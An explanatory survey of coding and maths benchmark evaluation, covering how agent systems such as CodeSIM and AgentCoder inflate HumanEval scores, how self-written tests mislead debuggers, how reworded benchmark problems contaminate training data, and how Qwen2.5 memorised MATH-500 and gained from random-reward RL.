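The last column is inferred from the reported scores. Reflexion and LATS had left out three of the 164 problems, leaving 161, but 96.95 percent matches 159 out of 164 and no whole number out of 161. CodeSIM's 95.1 percent also fits only 164. AgentCoder's 96.3 percent fits both totals, but its 79.9 percent with GPT-3.5 fits only 164.

The "model alone" figures are less reliable. AgentCoder appears to add 28.7 points to GPT-4's score, but Kapoor and colleagues measured 86.5 percent for the June 2023 version of GPT-4 alone, which would reduce the gain to about 10 points. The AgentCoder paper also reports 57.9 percent for GPT-4 Turbo, barely above GPT-3.5, whereas OpenAI measured 83.7 percent for that model's first preview.

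Some papers also reuse low baselines from earlier papers. LCP's developers report that it improved GPT-3.5 by 54.3 percent on HumanEval and 74.5 percent on MBPP. These relative gains imply baselines of 57.3 and 52.2, the same figures as in the AgentCoder paper. Islam and colleagues measured GPT-3.5 at 71.3 on HumanEval, and against that baseline LCP's score of 88.4 is a gain of 17 points instead of 31. Their own GPT-4 baseline of 80.1 percent seems to be the one Shinn and colleagues had published for Reflexion, since it corresponds to 129 out of 161 problems but to no whole number out of HumanEval's 164.

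Islam and colleagues tried to reproduce AgentCoder and gave up after spending about $500. They got 56.7 percent with GPT-3.5 and 17.7 percent with GPT-4. The GPT-4 result is so far below what the model scores alone that something in the run probably broke. That makes it poor evidence against the design, but the 96.3 percent score remains unconfirmed. They also found that on MBPP, AgentCoder had access to all the test cases during the run, including those used for scoring.

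### One problem through CodeSIM

One HumanEval problem asks for a function `generate_integers(a, b)` that returns the even digits between a and b in ascending order. The docstring has three examples: the inputs (2, 8) and (8, 2) both give [2, 4, 6, 8], and (10, 14) gives an empty list. CodeSIM handled it like this:

1. The planner recalled a similar problem, finding the odd numbers between two integers, and wrote a plan: loop from the smaller input to the larger and keep every even number.
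2. The planner then checked the plan by hand on (2, 8), got [2, 4, 6, 8] and approved it.
3. The coder turned the plan into a program, shortened here:

```python
def generate_integers(a, b):
    low, high = min(a, b), max(a, b)
    return [n for n in range(low, high + 1) if n % 2 == 0]
```

4. CodeSIM ran the examples. For (10, 14) the program returned [10, 12, 14] instead of an empty list.
5. The debugger received the plan, the code and the failed example. It traced the program on (10, 14), concluded that the task was about digits and not whole numbers, and wrote a version that keeps only even digits within the range. No digit is as large as 10, so this example now gives an empty list.

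If the new version had failed, the debugger could have tried four more times. If those attempts had also failed, CodeSIM would have started again with a new plan, up to five plans in all. Each plan can lead to six programs, so the system can run up to 30 programs on the examples before it submits one. Such long runs are rare. With GPT-4o, CodeSIM averages four model calls per problem, the same number it used here.

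A wrong plan passed the hand check because the check used an example on which both readings of the task give the same result. The error appeared only when CodeSIM ran the code on the third example.

Simulation seems to help a little. Without simulation in planning or debugging, CodeSIM with GPT-4o scored 92.1 percent, five problems below the full system. But the paper doesn't compare this with plain retries using GPT-4o, and its scores for Reflexion with GPT-4o vary across three tables (87.2, 88.0 and 91.0 percent), a wider range than the gain from simulation.

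### The share of the base model

CodeSIM's results with an older and a newer model make it possible to separate the two sources of improvement. GPT-3.5 scored 71.3 alone and 86.0 inside CodeSIM, while GPT-4o scored 90.2 alone and 95.1 inside it. From GPT-3.5 alone to CodeSIM with GPT-4o is a rise of 23.8 points. How to divide it depends on which change comes first:

- Changing the model first adds 18.9 points, and CodeSIM then adds 4.9.
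- Adding CodeSIM first gives 14.7 points, and the newer model then adds 9.1.

The two orders give different answers because the newer model and the system fix many of the same problems, so whichever is added second has fewer left to fix. Neither order is more correct. Averaging the results gives 14.0 points for the model and 9.8 for the system.

Weaker models have more to gain from agent systems. *AdaCoder* (2025), which describes another multi-agent system, reports a rise from 32.7 to 63.4 percent for CodeLlama-Python-7B, a small open model. CodeSIM raised Llama 3.1 70B from 57.3 to 90.2 percent, the same score as GPT-4o alone. Part of that gain may only correct for a poor prompt, since the same Llama model scored 75.6 percent when asked to reason step by step. On HumanEval+, which has the same problems but about eighty times as many tests, Llama with CodeSIM scored 76.2 percent, below GPT-4o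 alone at 82.3 percent.

*Kolpona* (2026) separates the model's contribution from the agents' more cleanly. Its developers edited a small model's weights without the usual gradient-based training, then put the model into a system of agents that can run the example tests. On HumanEval+, the original model scored 84.8 percent, and the edited model scored 91.5 percent both alone and inside the system, so the editing accounts for the entire gain. The developers didn't run the original model inside the system, so the agents might still have helped a weaker model.

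### Nineteen models and six approaches

Ashrafi, Bouktif and Mediani (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Code Generation*, tested whether using more agents produces better code. They ran 19 models, from small open ones to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in six setups. The simplest was a single prompt, and the others combined an analyst that writes a plan, a coder, a tester that reviews the code, and a debugger modelled on LDB. The table shows the average score over all 19 models.

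| Approach | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 56.5 | 51.7 |
| Analyst and coder | 56.7 | 49.9 |
| Analyst, coder and tester | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| Debugger | 63.9 | 58.2 |
| Analyst and coder, then debugger | 64.6 | 58.8 |
| Analyst, coder and tester, then debugger | 64.8 | 57.6 |

Nearly all the improvement came from the debugger, the only part that runs the code on example tests. Without it, the analyst and tester added less than a point on HumanEval and made results worse on HumanEval+. The full chain had the highest average on HumanEval, but its lead over the debugger alone was not statistically significant even at a lenient 15 percent threshold. On HumanEval+, the full chain did worse than the debugger alone, and the version without a tester did best.

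The comparison is slightly unfair to the combined approaches, because the debugger had up to ten rounds when it worked alone and only four after the other agents. The averages also hide large differences between models. The full chain scored 11.6 points higher than the debugger alone with GPT-4o-mini, but 7.3 points lower with Llama 3 8B. Gemini 1.0 Pro scored 3 percent with a single prompt and 47.5 percent with the full chain. A model of that class should solve far more than 3 percent of HumanEval, so the agents were probably recovering answers that the single-prompt harness could not read.

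Of the 114 combinations of model and approach, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the full chain scored above 95 percent on HumanEval, at 95.7 percent. The model alone scored 92.7 percent. Adding the agents and debugger raised the number of problems solved by five on HumanEval and by one on HumanEval+.

A model's baseline score can vary between studies by almost as much as these systems add. Ashrafi and colleagues measured GPT-4o at 86.0 percent with a single prompt, while Islam and colleagues measured the same August 2024 version at 90.2 percent. The difference is seven problems, and CodeSIM's gain over GPT-4o was eight.

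### How self-written tests mislead a debugger

Systems that write their own tests, such as Reflexion and AgentCoder, risk sending correct programs back for repair. A model that misreads a problem will also get the expected outputs wrong.

Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, measured the damage with four models. Each wrote a program and ten tests per problem. If the program failed a test, the model saw the input, the expected output and the actual output, and could revise its code. The researchers then repeated the experiment with tests from the benchmark itself. These are the HumanEval scores after one round:

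| Model | First program | Self-written tests | Benchmark's tests | Variable values only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.1 | 89.0 | 93.9 | 93.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.5 | 87.2 | 97.0 | 93.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.9 | 74.4 | 84.1 | 81.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 86.0 | 84.1 | 86.6 | 86.6 |

Every model scored lower with self-written tests and higher with the benchmark's tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost twelve problems with self-written tests and gained four with the benchmark's.

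GPT-4o's individual tests had the right expected output 89.8 percent of the time, but only 59 percent of its ten-test suites were entirely correct. The other 67 of the 164 problems had at least one wrong test, which a correct program would fail. GPT-4o had written only 13 wrong programs, so even if all 13 were for those 67 problems, 54 correct programs would have failed their tests. The debugger therefore received at least four false alarms for every real bug. With twenty tests per problem, the share of entirely correct suites fell to 48 percent.

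In one case, GPT-4o wrote a correct version of a function called `can_arrange`, then rewrote it to match a test that GPT-4o had also written. The expected answer in that test was 1, but the problem's description implies 4.

On harder problems, a failed test is more likely to mean a real bug. GPT-4o solved 46.0 percent of a set of recent contest problems at the first attempt and 49.3 percent after a round of feedback. The feedback showed only that its program had failed and left out the expected output, which might have been wrong.

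The last column of the table shows a way to avoid the problem. The model receives the values of the variables as the program runs, as in LDB, but no expected output or verdict, so it has to judge whether the steps match the description. This did less harm than self-written tests, though the gains were at most two problems.

CodeSIM gave a similar result. With GPT-3.5, adding five tests per problem that the system wrote itself lowered its score from 86 to 78 percent, while adding five correct tests from an extended version of HumanEval raised it to 89 percent. *ExecuGraph* (2026) reports a similar problem with a reviewer agent. Early in development, a confident but mistaken reviewer suppressed correct code, so the reviewer can no longer block a program.

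These results are hard to reconcile with AgentCoder, whose tests were about as accurate as GPT-4o's but seemed to add many points. They also raise the question of whether Reflexion checked programs against the hidden scoring tests before repairing them, which would have protected correct programs from false alarms. Chen, Tao and colleagues write that it did, but Shinn and colleagues describe no such step.

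### The same problems in other words

A robust system should still solve a problem when someone rewords it without changing its meaning. *Understanding and Bridging the Planner-Coder Gap* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three multi-agent systems (SCCG, MetaGPT and PairCoder), each with GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Coder-V2.

The researchers took problems that a system had solved and had GPT-4o reword them by rephrasing, adding, splitting or merging sentences. The system attempted each new version ten times. If all ten attempts failed, the researchers counted the problem as lost. Otherwise, they kept the versions that had lowered the success rate or changed the plan most, and reworded those again.

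On HumanEval, the share of problems solved in at least one of ten attempts fell by between 10.0 and 42.2 percent of its original value. PairCoder with GPT-4o fell from 84.8 to 76.2 percent, and MetaGPT with GPT-3.5 from 70.7 to 40.9 percent. Across all four datasets in the study, the drops ranged from 7.9 to 83.3 percent.

These are worst cases, because the search kept going until it found wordings that broke the system. A single random rewording would do much less harm. Lyu and colleagues also didn't test the base models alone, so some of the fragility may come from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o rather than from dividing the work among agents.

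Dividing the work between planner and coder does seem to have caused most of the 150 failures they analyzed. In 113 of them, the plan was correct but too vague, and the coder misread it. For example, one problem requires deleting every element that occurs more than once in a list. The planner wrote "remove all duplicates", and the coder kept one copy of each. A single model working from the full description would not have lost that detail in a handoff, although it might have made the same mistake if the description were ambiguous.

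To repair this, Lyu and colleagues added a monitor agent that explains the plan to the coder and checks the code against it. They also spread the ten attempts over three wordings of each problem. The repaired systems solved between 40.0 and 88.9 percent of the lost problems. Ten more attempts without any repair might also have solved some of these, but the study did not include that control.

### When the system's score is the right one

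Someone choosing a coding tool has good reason to judge it by the whole system's score, because the base model's score alone would be misleading. If CodeSIM gets a free model to write correct functions 90 percent of the time, it makes no difference to the user whether the model or the loop is responsible. Four calls per problem is also a modest amount of computation.

The score applies to a user's own tasks only if they also come with example tests. HumanEval has nearly three examples per problem on average, and CodeSIM depends on them. PairCoder also relies on examples to refine its code, and its score was among those that fell least when HumanEval problems were reworded. On CoderEval, which draws functions from real GitHub projects and provides no example tests, rewording lowered PairCoder's score with GPT-4o from 47.6 to 15.9 percent.

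The system's score also hides differences between base models. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4o was about seven points ahead of the November 2023 preview of GPT-4. Inside CodeSIM, they scored 95.1 and 94.5 percent, a difference of one problem. The CodeSIM scores alone make the two models look equal, but the gap would show on a task with no examples to run. To find the gap, an evaluator has to run each model both alone and inside the system, with the same prompts and grading code.

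## Training on reworded HumanEval problems

Testing a model without an agent system still doesn't show how much of its score comes from training on the benchmark problems. Developers usually search their training data for these problems and remove the copies they find. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* that this search can miss reworded copies, and that training on them can still raise a score by more than 40 points.

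### The experiment

Yang and colleagues had a strong language model rewrite the HumanEval problems and their solutions. They told it to rename the variables, reword the comments, invent new input-output examples, replace `for` loops with `while` loops and, where possible, use a different algorithm. It could also add lines that do nothing. If a standard search could still match the new version to the original, they had the model rewrite it again. The model also translated the problems from Python into C, JavaScript, Rust, Go and Java.

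The researchers then trained two sizes of CodeLlama, an open coding model from Meta, on different versions of the problems and tested the models on the original HumanEval. The table gives their pass@1 scores.

| Extra training data | CodeLlama 7B | CodeLlama 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9 | 36.0 |
| Problems translated into C | 45.7 | 48.2 |
| Problems translated into all five languages | 59.8 | 67.1 |
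| Problems reworded in Python | 67.7 | 81.1 |
| The original problems | 100 | 100 |

After training on the reworded Python problems, the larger model solved 133 of the 164 original problems, 74 more than before. Training on only the C versions raised its score by 12 percentage points, even though it had to answer in Python. Training on reworded problems also raised Llama 2 13B's score on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, from 28.7 to 95.3 percent.

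Yang and colleagues compare their 13-billion-parameter model's score of 81.1 percent with the 67.0 percent OpenAI published for GPT-4 in March 2023. Kapoor and colleagues later measured 86.5 percent for the June 2023 version of GPT-4, so the claim that the smaller model had caught up with GPT-4 depends on the older figure.

The experiment has no control in which the model trains on the same number of unrelated problems, so some of the gain, though probably not much, could come from practice at writing short Python functions. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023), which introduced Microsoft's small coding model phi-1, reports that training on about 880,000 synthetic exercises raised the model's HumanEval score from 29 to 51 percent. CodeLlama 13B gained twice as many points from at most 164 reworded problems.

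The result is still a worst case, because the extra training data contained only benchmark problems. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) lists a Google case study in which a Gemini model whose training data included all of HumanEval gained 14.6 points.

### Why the usual searches miss a reworded problem

The most common check is n-gram overlap, which cuts each benchmark problem into overlapping runs of n words and looks for the same runs in the training data. OpenAI used runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4. Some researchers also count how many of the runs appear. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) classified a problem as clean if less than 20 percent of its 50-character strings appeared in a large collection of web text, and dirty if at least 80 percent did. It found non-trivial contamination in 12 of 24 benchmarks.

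One HumanEval problem is to write a function `sum_to_n` that "sums numbers from 1 to n", and the reference solution is `sum(range(n + 1))`. Yang and colleagues found a version of it in CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 training examples generated by an OpenAI model. In that version, the task is a "summation of all numbers between 1 to n", and the solution adds the numbers one at a time in a loop.

The longest run of words the two descriptions share is "1 to n", so a search for runs of 10 or 13 matching words finds nothing. A search for runs of three would find the pair, along with a huge number of unrelated texts. Even long matches can be accidental. The phi-1 team found four HumanEval problems that shared a 13-word run with their exercises, and all four were false positives. In one pair, the descriptions defined the frequency of an integer in the same words but asked for different calculations.

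Embedding similarity search compares meaning instead of wording. A model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. For two vectors a and b, the usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The two summing problems should score high, but so should `sum_to_n` paired with a function that adds only the even numbers from 1 to n, which is a different problem. Someone has to choose the threshold for a match. If it is too high, the search misses the reworded problem, and if it is too low, the search also flags the even-number problem.

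No single similarity threshold works everywhere. On HumanEval, Yang and colleagues used 0.9 with one embedding model and 0.6 with another. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of Olmo 3, an open model. Even among pairs with a similarity above 0.8, only 60 to 85 percent were real duplicates.

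### A language model as the detector

Yang and colleagues' own detector uses an embedding search to find the k training items most similar to each benchmark problem. GPT-4 then checks whether each item is a reworded version of the problem. The search keeps the cost of using GPT-4 down by limiting it to k comparisons per problem, and GPT-4's judgment replaces the similarity threshold.

To compare the methods, the researchers made sets of 200 pairs. In each set, half the pairs consisted of a HumanEval problem and a copy or reworded version of it, and the other half were random. The researchers scored each method by F1, which is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of flagged pairs that match and R is the share of matching pairs that the method flags.

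| Method | Exact copies | Reworded in Python | Translated into C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-word overlap | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Embeddings from CodeLlama | 0.966 | 0.903 | 0.438 |
| Embeddings from a general text model | 0.985 | 0.938 | 0.774 |
| Embedding search, then GPT-4 | 1 | 0.995 | 0.974 |

The comparison favours the new detector. The rewriting model had instructions to avoid repeated words, so word overlap was bound to score zero. The random pairs are also easy to reject because most have nothing in common. A pair like `sum_to_n` and the even-number function would be a harder test.

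Spiesberger and colleagues provide better evidence that word matching fails in practice, because they studied duplicates that were already in Olmo 3's data. They defined a duplicate broadly, as a training item from which a model could learn to solve the test problem. A language model found such items for every problem in MBPP, the other common set of short Python tasks. When the researchers applied several developers' published filters to these pairs of test problems and training items, the filters together removed 0.57 percent of the pairs. The researchers also labelled 190 pairs by hand and found that the language model had wrongly flagged at most 5.5 percent of the non-duplicates.

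Some developers no longer rely on word matching alone. Google reports in *Gemini 2.5* (2025) that it added semantic similarity and model-based checks to its n-gram filter.

### How much of HumanEval is in real training data

Yang and colleagues ran their detector on several datasets that developers use to train coding models. They searched only samples of 2.4 to 16 gigabytes from the three large code collections, so the full collections probably contain more reworded problems than they found.

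| Dataset | HumanEval problems found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The Stack (public code, sample) | 31 | 18.9% |
| StarCoder-Data (public code, sample) | 26 | 15.9% |
| RedPajama (public code, sample) | 14 | 8.5% |
| CodeExercise-Python (exercises) | 26 | 15.9% |
| CodeAlpaca (synthetic instructions) | 21 | 12.8% |
| Evol-Instruct-Code (synthetic instructions) | 13 | 7.9% |

MATH test problems had also leaked into training data. As of September 2023, MathInstruct, a collection of mathematics training data, contained versions of 769 of the 5,000 MATH test problems. Some were word-for-word copies with a request to write a program added at the end. MATH's own training set includes rewordings of 79 test problems. For example, one test problem is to count the three-digit positive integers that are multiples of 11, and a training problem is to count those that are divisible by 11.

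Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, searched for HumanEval's reference solutions instead of its descriptions. For each solution, they found the 500 stretches of training code that needed the fewest single-character changes to match it. They then ran a plagiarism detector that compares program structure and ignores variable names. They counted a solution as seen if either method gave a perfect score. They found 12.2 percent of the solutions in the Pile, a large collection of text and code, and 18.9 percent in the Stack, although the Stack's developers had removed HumanEval problems by string matching.

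These counts include some false matches and miss some real ones. The plagiarism detector gave a perfect score to a pair of functions, one counting the numbers that are at least zero and the other counting those that are at most zero. Riddell and colleagues searched only part of each collection, and looked for only one of the many correct solutions to each problem.

Stricter definitions of contamination give much lower figures. *The Fault in our Stars* (2024) reports no HumanEval contamination for three models trained on the Stack. It searched for the original dataset in the Stack and for clones of the reference solutions in the models' output, so it could easily have missed reworded problems. *LessLeak-Bench* (2025) reports average leakage of 4.8 percent for Python benchmarks, though some had much more.

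For most leading models, nobody outside the company can run such a search. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) found that most developers publish no figures on overlap and that outsiders lack access to the data. Outsiders can instead use membership inference, which tries to tell from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data. *Keep Evaluation Fair* (Zhao and Yu, 2026) introduced a version for code that also checks whether the generated program works and how closely it resembles known code. This version beat eight earlier methods in most of the paper's tests.

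### How the problems reach a model

The simplest way for HumanEval problems to enter training data is through copies on the web. In *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets*, Matton, Sherborne and colleagues (2024) searched GitHub for every HumanEval prompt and found each one at least 43 times, with a median of 99. Many of the hits were copies of the whole dataset. Problems can also leak when customers test a model on HumanEval through the developer's own service, because the developer may later train on those conversations.

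Matton and colleagues gave a commercial model the openings of several HumanEval prompts to see whether it would fill in the rest. One prompt stopped just after asking for a function that takes three numbers and returns true. The model added the missing condition, that one number equals the sum of the other two. Few people would guess that condition from the opening, so the model had probably seen the problem. Other researchers later ran a similar test on MATH.

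Leakage through synthetic data is harder to notice. Developers often use one model to write training exercises for another, and the first model may reproduce benchmark problems from its own training data. HumanEval's `x_or_y` returns x if n is prime and y if it is not, and one of its examples is `x_or_y(7, 34, 12)`. Evol-instruct, a widely used set of about 110,000 synthetic prompts, contains the same task with the same three numbers, but in reworded English and a different programming language. Two people could think of the task independently, but they would be very unlikely to choose the same numbers.

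Matton and colleagues then added evol-instruct to the training data of Command R, a model from their company, Cohere. Its HumanEval score rose by 9 percent and its MBPP score by 2 percent. Its score on LBPP, a set of 161 harder problems they commissioned for the study, did not change. Leakage could explain these results, but a simpler explanation is that there are only so many short interview-style problems, and a large synthetic dataset may cover most of them without copying any. Training on such a dataset would help with HumanEval and do little for harder problems.

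A benchmark can influence a model even if none of its problems are in the training data. Developers save many versions of a model during training and may release the one with the best HumanEval score. Suppose ten versions are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of two points. The best will then score about three points above the average. Matton and colleagues compare this kind of selection to p-hacking, in which a researcher tries many analyses and publishes the most favourable one.

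They suspect this kind of overfitting because some models rank much higher on HumanEval than on LBPP. Mistral Large ranked first of 28 models on HumanEval, with 92 percent, and fifth on LBPP, with 50 percent. However, a harder test can change the order of models without any overfitting, and the two sets of scores were strongly correlated overall.

### Whether the model would have solved them anyway

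A leaked problem inflates a score only if the model would otherwise have failed it. If a share c of the problems has leaked, and the model solves a fraction a of those leaked problems but would have solved a fraction b without the leak, the leak adds c(a − b) to the score.

With c = 0.189, as in the Stack, and perfect recall (a = 1), a model that would have solved 30 percent of the leaked problems anyway gains 13.2 points, while one that would have solved 95 percent gains 0.9 points, or one and a half problems. Leaks are therefore weak evidence of whether a strong model can write short functions. They can still change the order at the top of a leaderboard, where a single problem often separates two systems.

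Developers usually estimate the effect of leaked problems by comparing the score on all problems with the score on the "clean" ones, those not found in the training data. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), 25 percent of HumanEval was in the training data. GPT-4 solved 67.0 percent of all the problems and 65.6 percent of the clean ones, which implies about 71 percent of the leaked ones. With only about 41 leaked problems, a gap of that size could easily be chance. But OpenAI searched for matching strings of 50 characters, so some of the clean problems may have been in the training data in reworded form.

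Sometimes there are too few clean problems to compare. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta found so much 8-word overlap between HumanEval and the training data that it could not estimate the effect of contamination on the score. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, Meta estimated that 52 percent of the test was contaminated, with almost no effect on the score.

Riddell and colleagues found a far larger gap with StarCoderBase, a 15.5-billion-parameter model trained on the Stack. It solved 64.5 percent of the HumanEval problems whose solutions it had seen and 22.6 percent of the others. Some of this gap could arise because easy problems have short, common solutions, which are more likely to turn up in any large collection of code. To check for this, the researchers compared StarCoderBase on MBPP with CodeGen-NL, which was trained on the Pile instead. StarCoderBase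 solved 71.2 percent of the 104 MBPP problems in the Stack and 33.8 percent of the rest. CodeGen-NL solved only 11.5 percent of the same 104 problems, against 19.6 percent of MBPP as a whole. Those problems were therefore not especially easy, and the leak probably did help StarCoderBase.

The same check doesn't work on HumanEval, because 16 of the 20 solutions found in the Pile were also in the Stack. Both models were trained on many of the same problems, so neither model's results can show how hard those problems are for a model that wasn't trained on them.

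The phi-1 team used a similar comparison to test whether their synthetic exercises had leaked HumanEval's answers to the model. They split HumanEval into 71 problems with a close match among the exercises and 93 without one, then removed the matching exercises and retrained the model.

| Model | 71 problems with a match | 93 without | All 164 |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1 | 81.7 | 26.9 | 50.6 |
| phi-1, retrained without the matches | 74.6 | 32.3 | 50.6 |
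| StarCoder | 57.7 | 29.0 | 41.5 |

StarCoder was not trained on these exercises, but it also scored 29 points higher on the problems with a match. A difference in difficulty may therefore explain about half of phi-1's 55-point gap. The share could be smaller, because Yang and colleagues found HumanEval problems in StarCoder's training data too.

Removing the matches left phi-1's score unchanged. When the team used a looser definition of a match and removed 40 percent of the exercises, the score fell to 45.1 percent, still above StarCoder's. Part of that drop may come from having less training data. The team concluded that contamination did not explain phi-1's performance.

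The table supports a narrower conclusion, that the original phi-1's whole lead over StarCoder came from problems that resembled its exercises. It solved 17 more of the matched problems than StarCoder and two fewer of the others. On 50 problems the team wrote to be unlike anything in the training data, GPT-4 graded phi-1 at 52 percent and StarCoder at 51. That is still impressive for a model one-twelfth the size of StarCoder, but phi-1's large lead on HumanEval did not carry over to these problems.

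To test the effect directly, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the MBPP problems, then evaluated it on both halves and on HumanEval.

| Extra training data | MBPP, trained half | MBPP, other half | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4 (all problems) | 46.4 (all problems) | 55.3 |
| Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| Reworded versions | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

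Training on exact copies helped mainly with the copied problems, but training on reworded versions helped almost as much with problems the model had not trained on. Comparing scores on leaked and clean problems would therefore have missed most of the effect. The reworded versions also seem to have raised the HumanEval score by nearly 12 points, a little over twice the standard error of the difference. Training on texts that were merely similar to MBPP problems did not have this effect.

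The researchers had chosen HumanEval as a control and expected its score to stay flat, as scores on related tests had in their experiments with two other benchmarks. The model may have become better at writing short Python functions in general, in which case the higher score is partly deserved. Or HumanEval and MBPP may be so similar that training for one also trains for the other. Either way, a developer could remove every copy of HumanEval from the training data, including reworded ones, and still get this gain from MBPP.

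## Qwen2.5 and MATH-500: problems completed from memory

MATH-500 consists of 500 problems that OpenAI chose at random from the MATH test set and held back when it used the other 4,500 for training. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, OpenAI trained a reward model, which scores another model's solutions, on human judgments of individual steps. Labellers marked 800,000 steps as positive, negative or neutral. The steps came from 75,000 machine-written solutions to about 12,000 problems, including the 4,500 test problems, which were added to reduce overfitting. OpenAI released the labels as a dataset called PRM800K.

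Anyone who trains a model on PRM800K, or on data derived from it, trains on 90 percent of the original 5,000 MATH test problems, so the model's score on the full set no longer measures how it handles new problems. Drawing another 500 at random doesn't help, since about 450 of them would be in PRM800K. Only the 500 problems that OpenAI held back avoid this overlap.

The MATH-500 problems were held out only from PRM800K. They and their worked solutions have been public on the web since 2021, like the rest of MATH, so they can end up in a model's training data. Alibaba has not released the training data for its Qwen2.5 models, so outsiders can't search it for the problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead tested whether the models could finish a MATH-500 problem after reading only the beginning.

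### The partial-prompt test

Wu and colleagues cut each problem off at 40, 60 or 80 percent of its length and let the model continue the text. They counted how often the continuation matched the rest of the problem exactly, and how often the model then gave the right answer. They had the model output the most likely token at each step, and they gave it the prompt as plain text, without the chat markers that normally set off a user's message.

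One MATH-500 problem begins "Suppose a and b are different prime numbers greater than". Given only these words, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, produced the number 2 and the rest of the question, which asks how many whole-number divisors a(2a + b) − 2a² + ab has. It then solved the problem. The expression simplifies to 2ab, a product of three different primes, so it has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 divisors. Mathematical skill is enough to solve the problem, but not to guess the expression from the opening words.

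The table shows results when the model saw only the first 60 percent of each problem. The last column gives the score when it saw the whole problem.

| Model | Problems | Rest reproduced exactly | Right answer from 60% | Right answer from 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 54.6 | 53.6 | 72.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 21.2 | 30.8 | 67.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH-500 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
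| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | MATH-500 | – | 15.0 | 43.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text of 273 of the 500 problems. Given only the first 40 percent of each problem, it still completed 196. It completed none of the problems in LiveMathBench, which were released after the model.

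The answer rates are weaker evidence than the completion rates. Llama 3.1 8B's 2.4 percent on partial problems doesn't show that it hasn't memorized them, because it answers only 1.6 percent correctly even when given the whole problem, having had no training in following instructions. The Instruct version of the same model, which has had that training, gets 15.0 percent right from partial problems. Some of MATH's endings may be easy to guess, or Llama may remember a few problems too. LiveMathBench is so hard that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solves only 7 percent of the complete problems, so its 2 percent on partial ones would be expected whether or not the problems had leaked.

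Difficulty affects completion rates much less than solve rates, because a model can reproduce a problem's text without solving it. The fairest comparison is between two years of the AIME, since the contest's style hardly changes. Given 80 percent of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 17 of the 30 problems from 2024 but only 5 of the 30 from 2025, which were written after the model was trained. Llama 3.1 8B completed 4 from 2024 and 3 from 2025. A few endings are evidently predictable from that much text, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B's drop is hard to explain without memorization.

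### Better scores from random rewards

Wu and colleagues were trying to explain a strange result from reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answer that earn a reward. For mathematics, the reward is normally 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for an incorrect one. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) instead used rewards that carried little or no information about correctness. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a separate set of problems and tested it on MATH-500, where it had scored 49.4 percent before the training.

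| Which responses earned a reward | MATH-500 after training | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 78.5 | 29.1 |
| Answers matching the majority of 64 earlier attempts | 76.5 | 27.1 |
| Answers matching a plausible but wrong answer | 73.5 | 24.1 |
| Half of all responses, at random | 70.8 | 21.4 |
| Any response with something in the answer box | 63.2 | 13.8 |

Rewarding Qwen2.5's responses by coin toss produced nearly three quarters of the gain that came from rewarding correct answers. Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed level or got worse when rewarded at random or for wrong answers.

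Coin tosses should teach a model nothing. The training method in these experiments, GRPO, samples a group of responses to each problem and gives response i the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

where r_i is its reward. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If the rewards are random, each response is as likely to go up as down, and the pushes should cancel out.

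Shao and colleagues traced the gain from random rewards to a safety limit called clipping. Once a token's probability has risen more than, say, 20 percent above its value at the start of a round, GRPO blocks updates that would raise it further but still allows those that would lower it. Below a matching lower limit, it allows only updates that would raise the probability. With random rewards, tokens that have moved too far therefore tend to drift back. Wu and colleagues give the example of a token that starts at a probability of 0.85. Its upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping can only pull it up. A token that starts at 0.5 has limits on both sides, at 0.4 and 0.6. Random rewards thus make a model more certain of what it was already likely to write. When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, random rewards brought no reliable gain.

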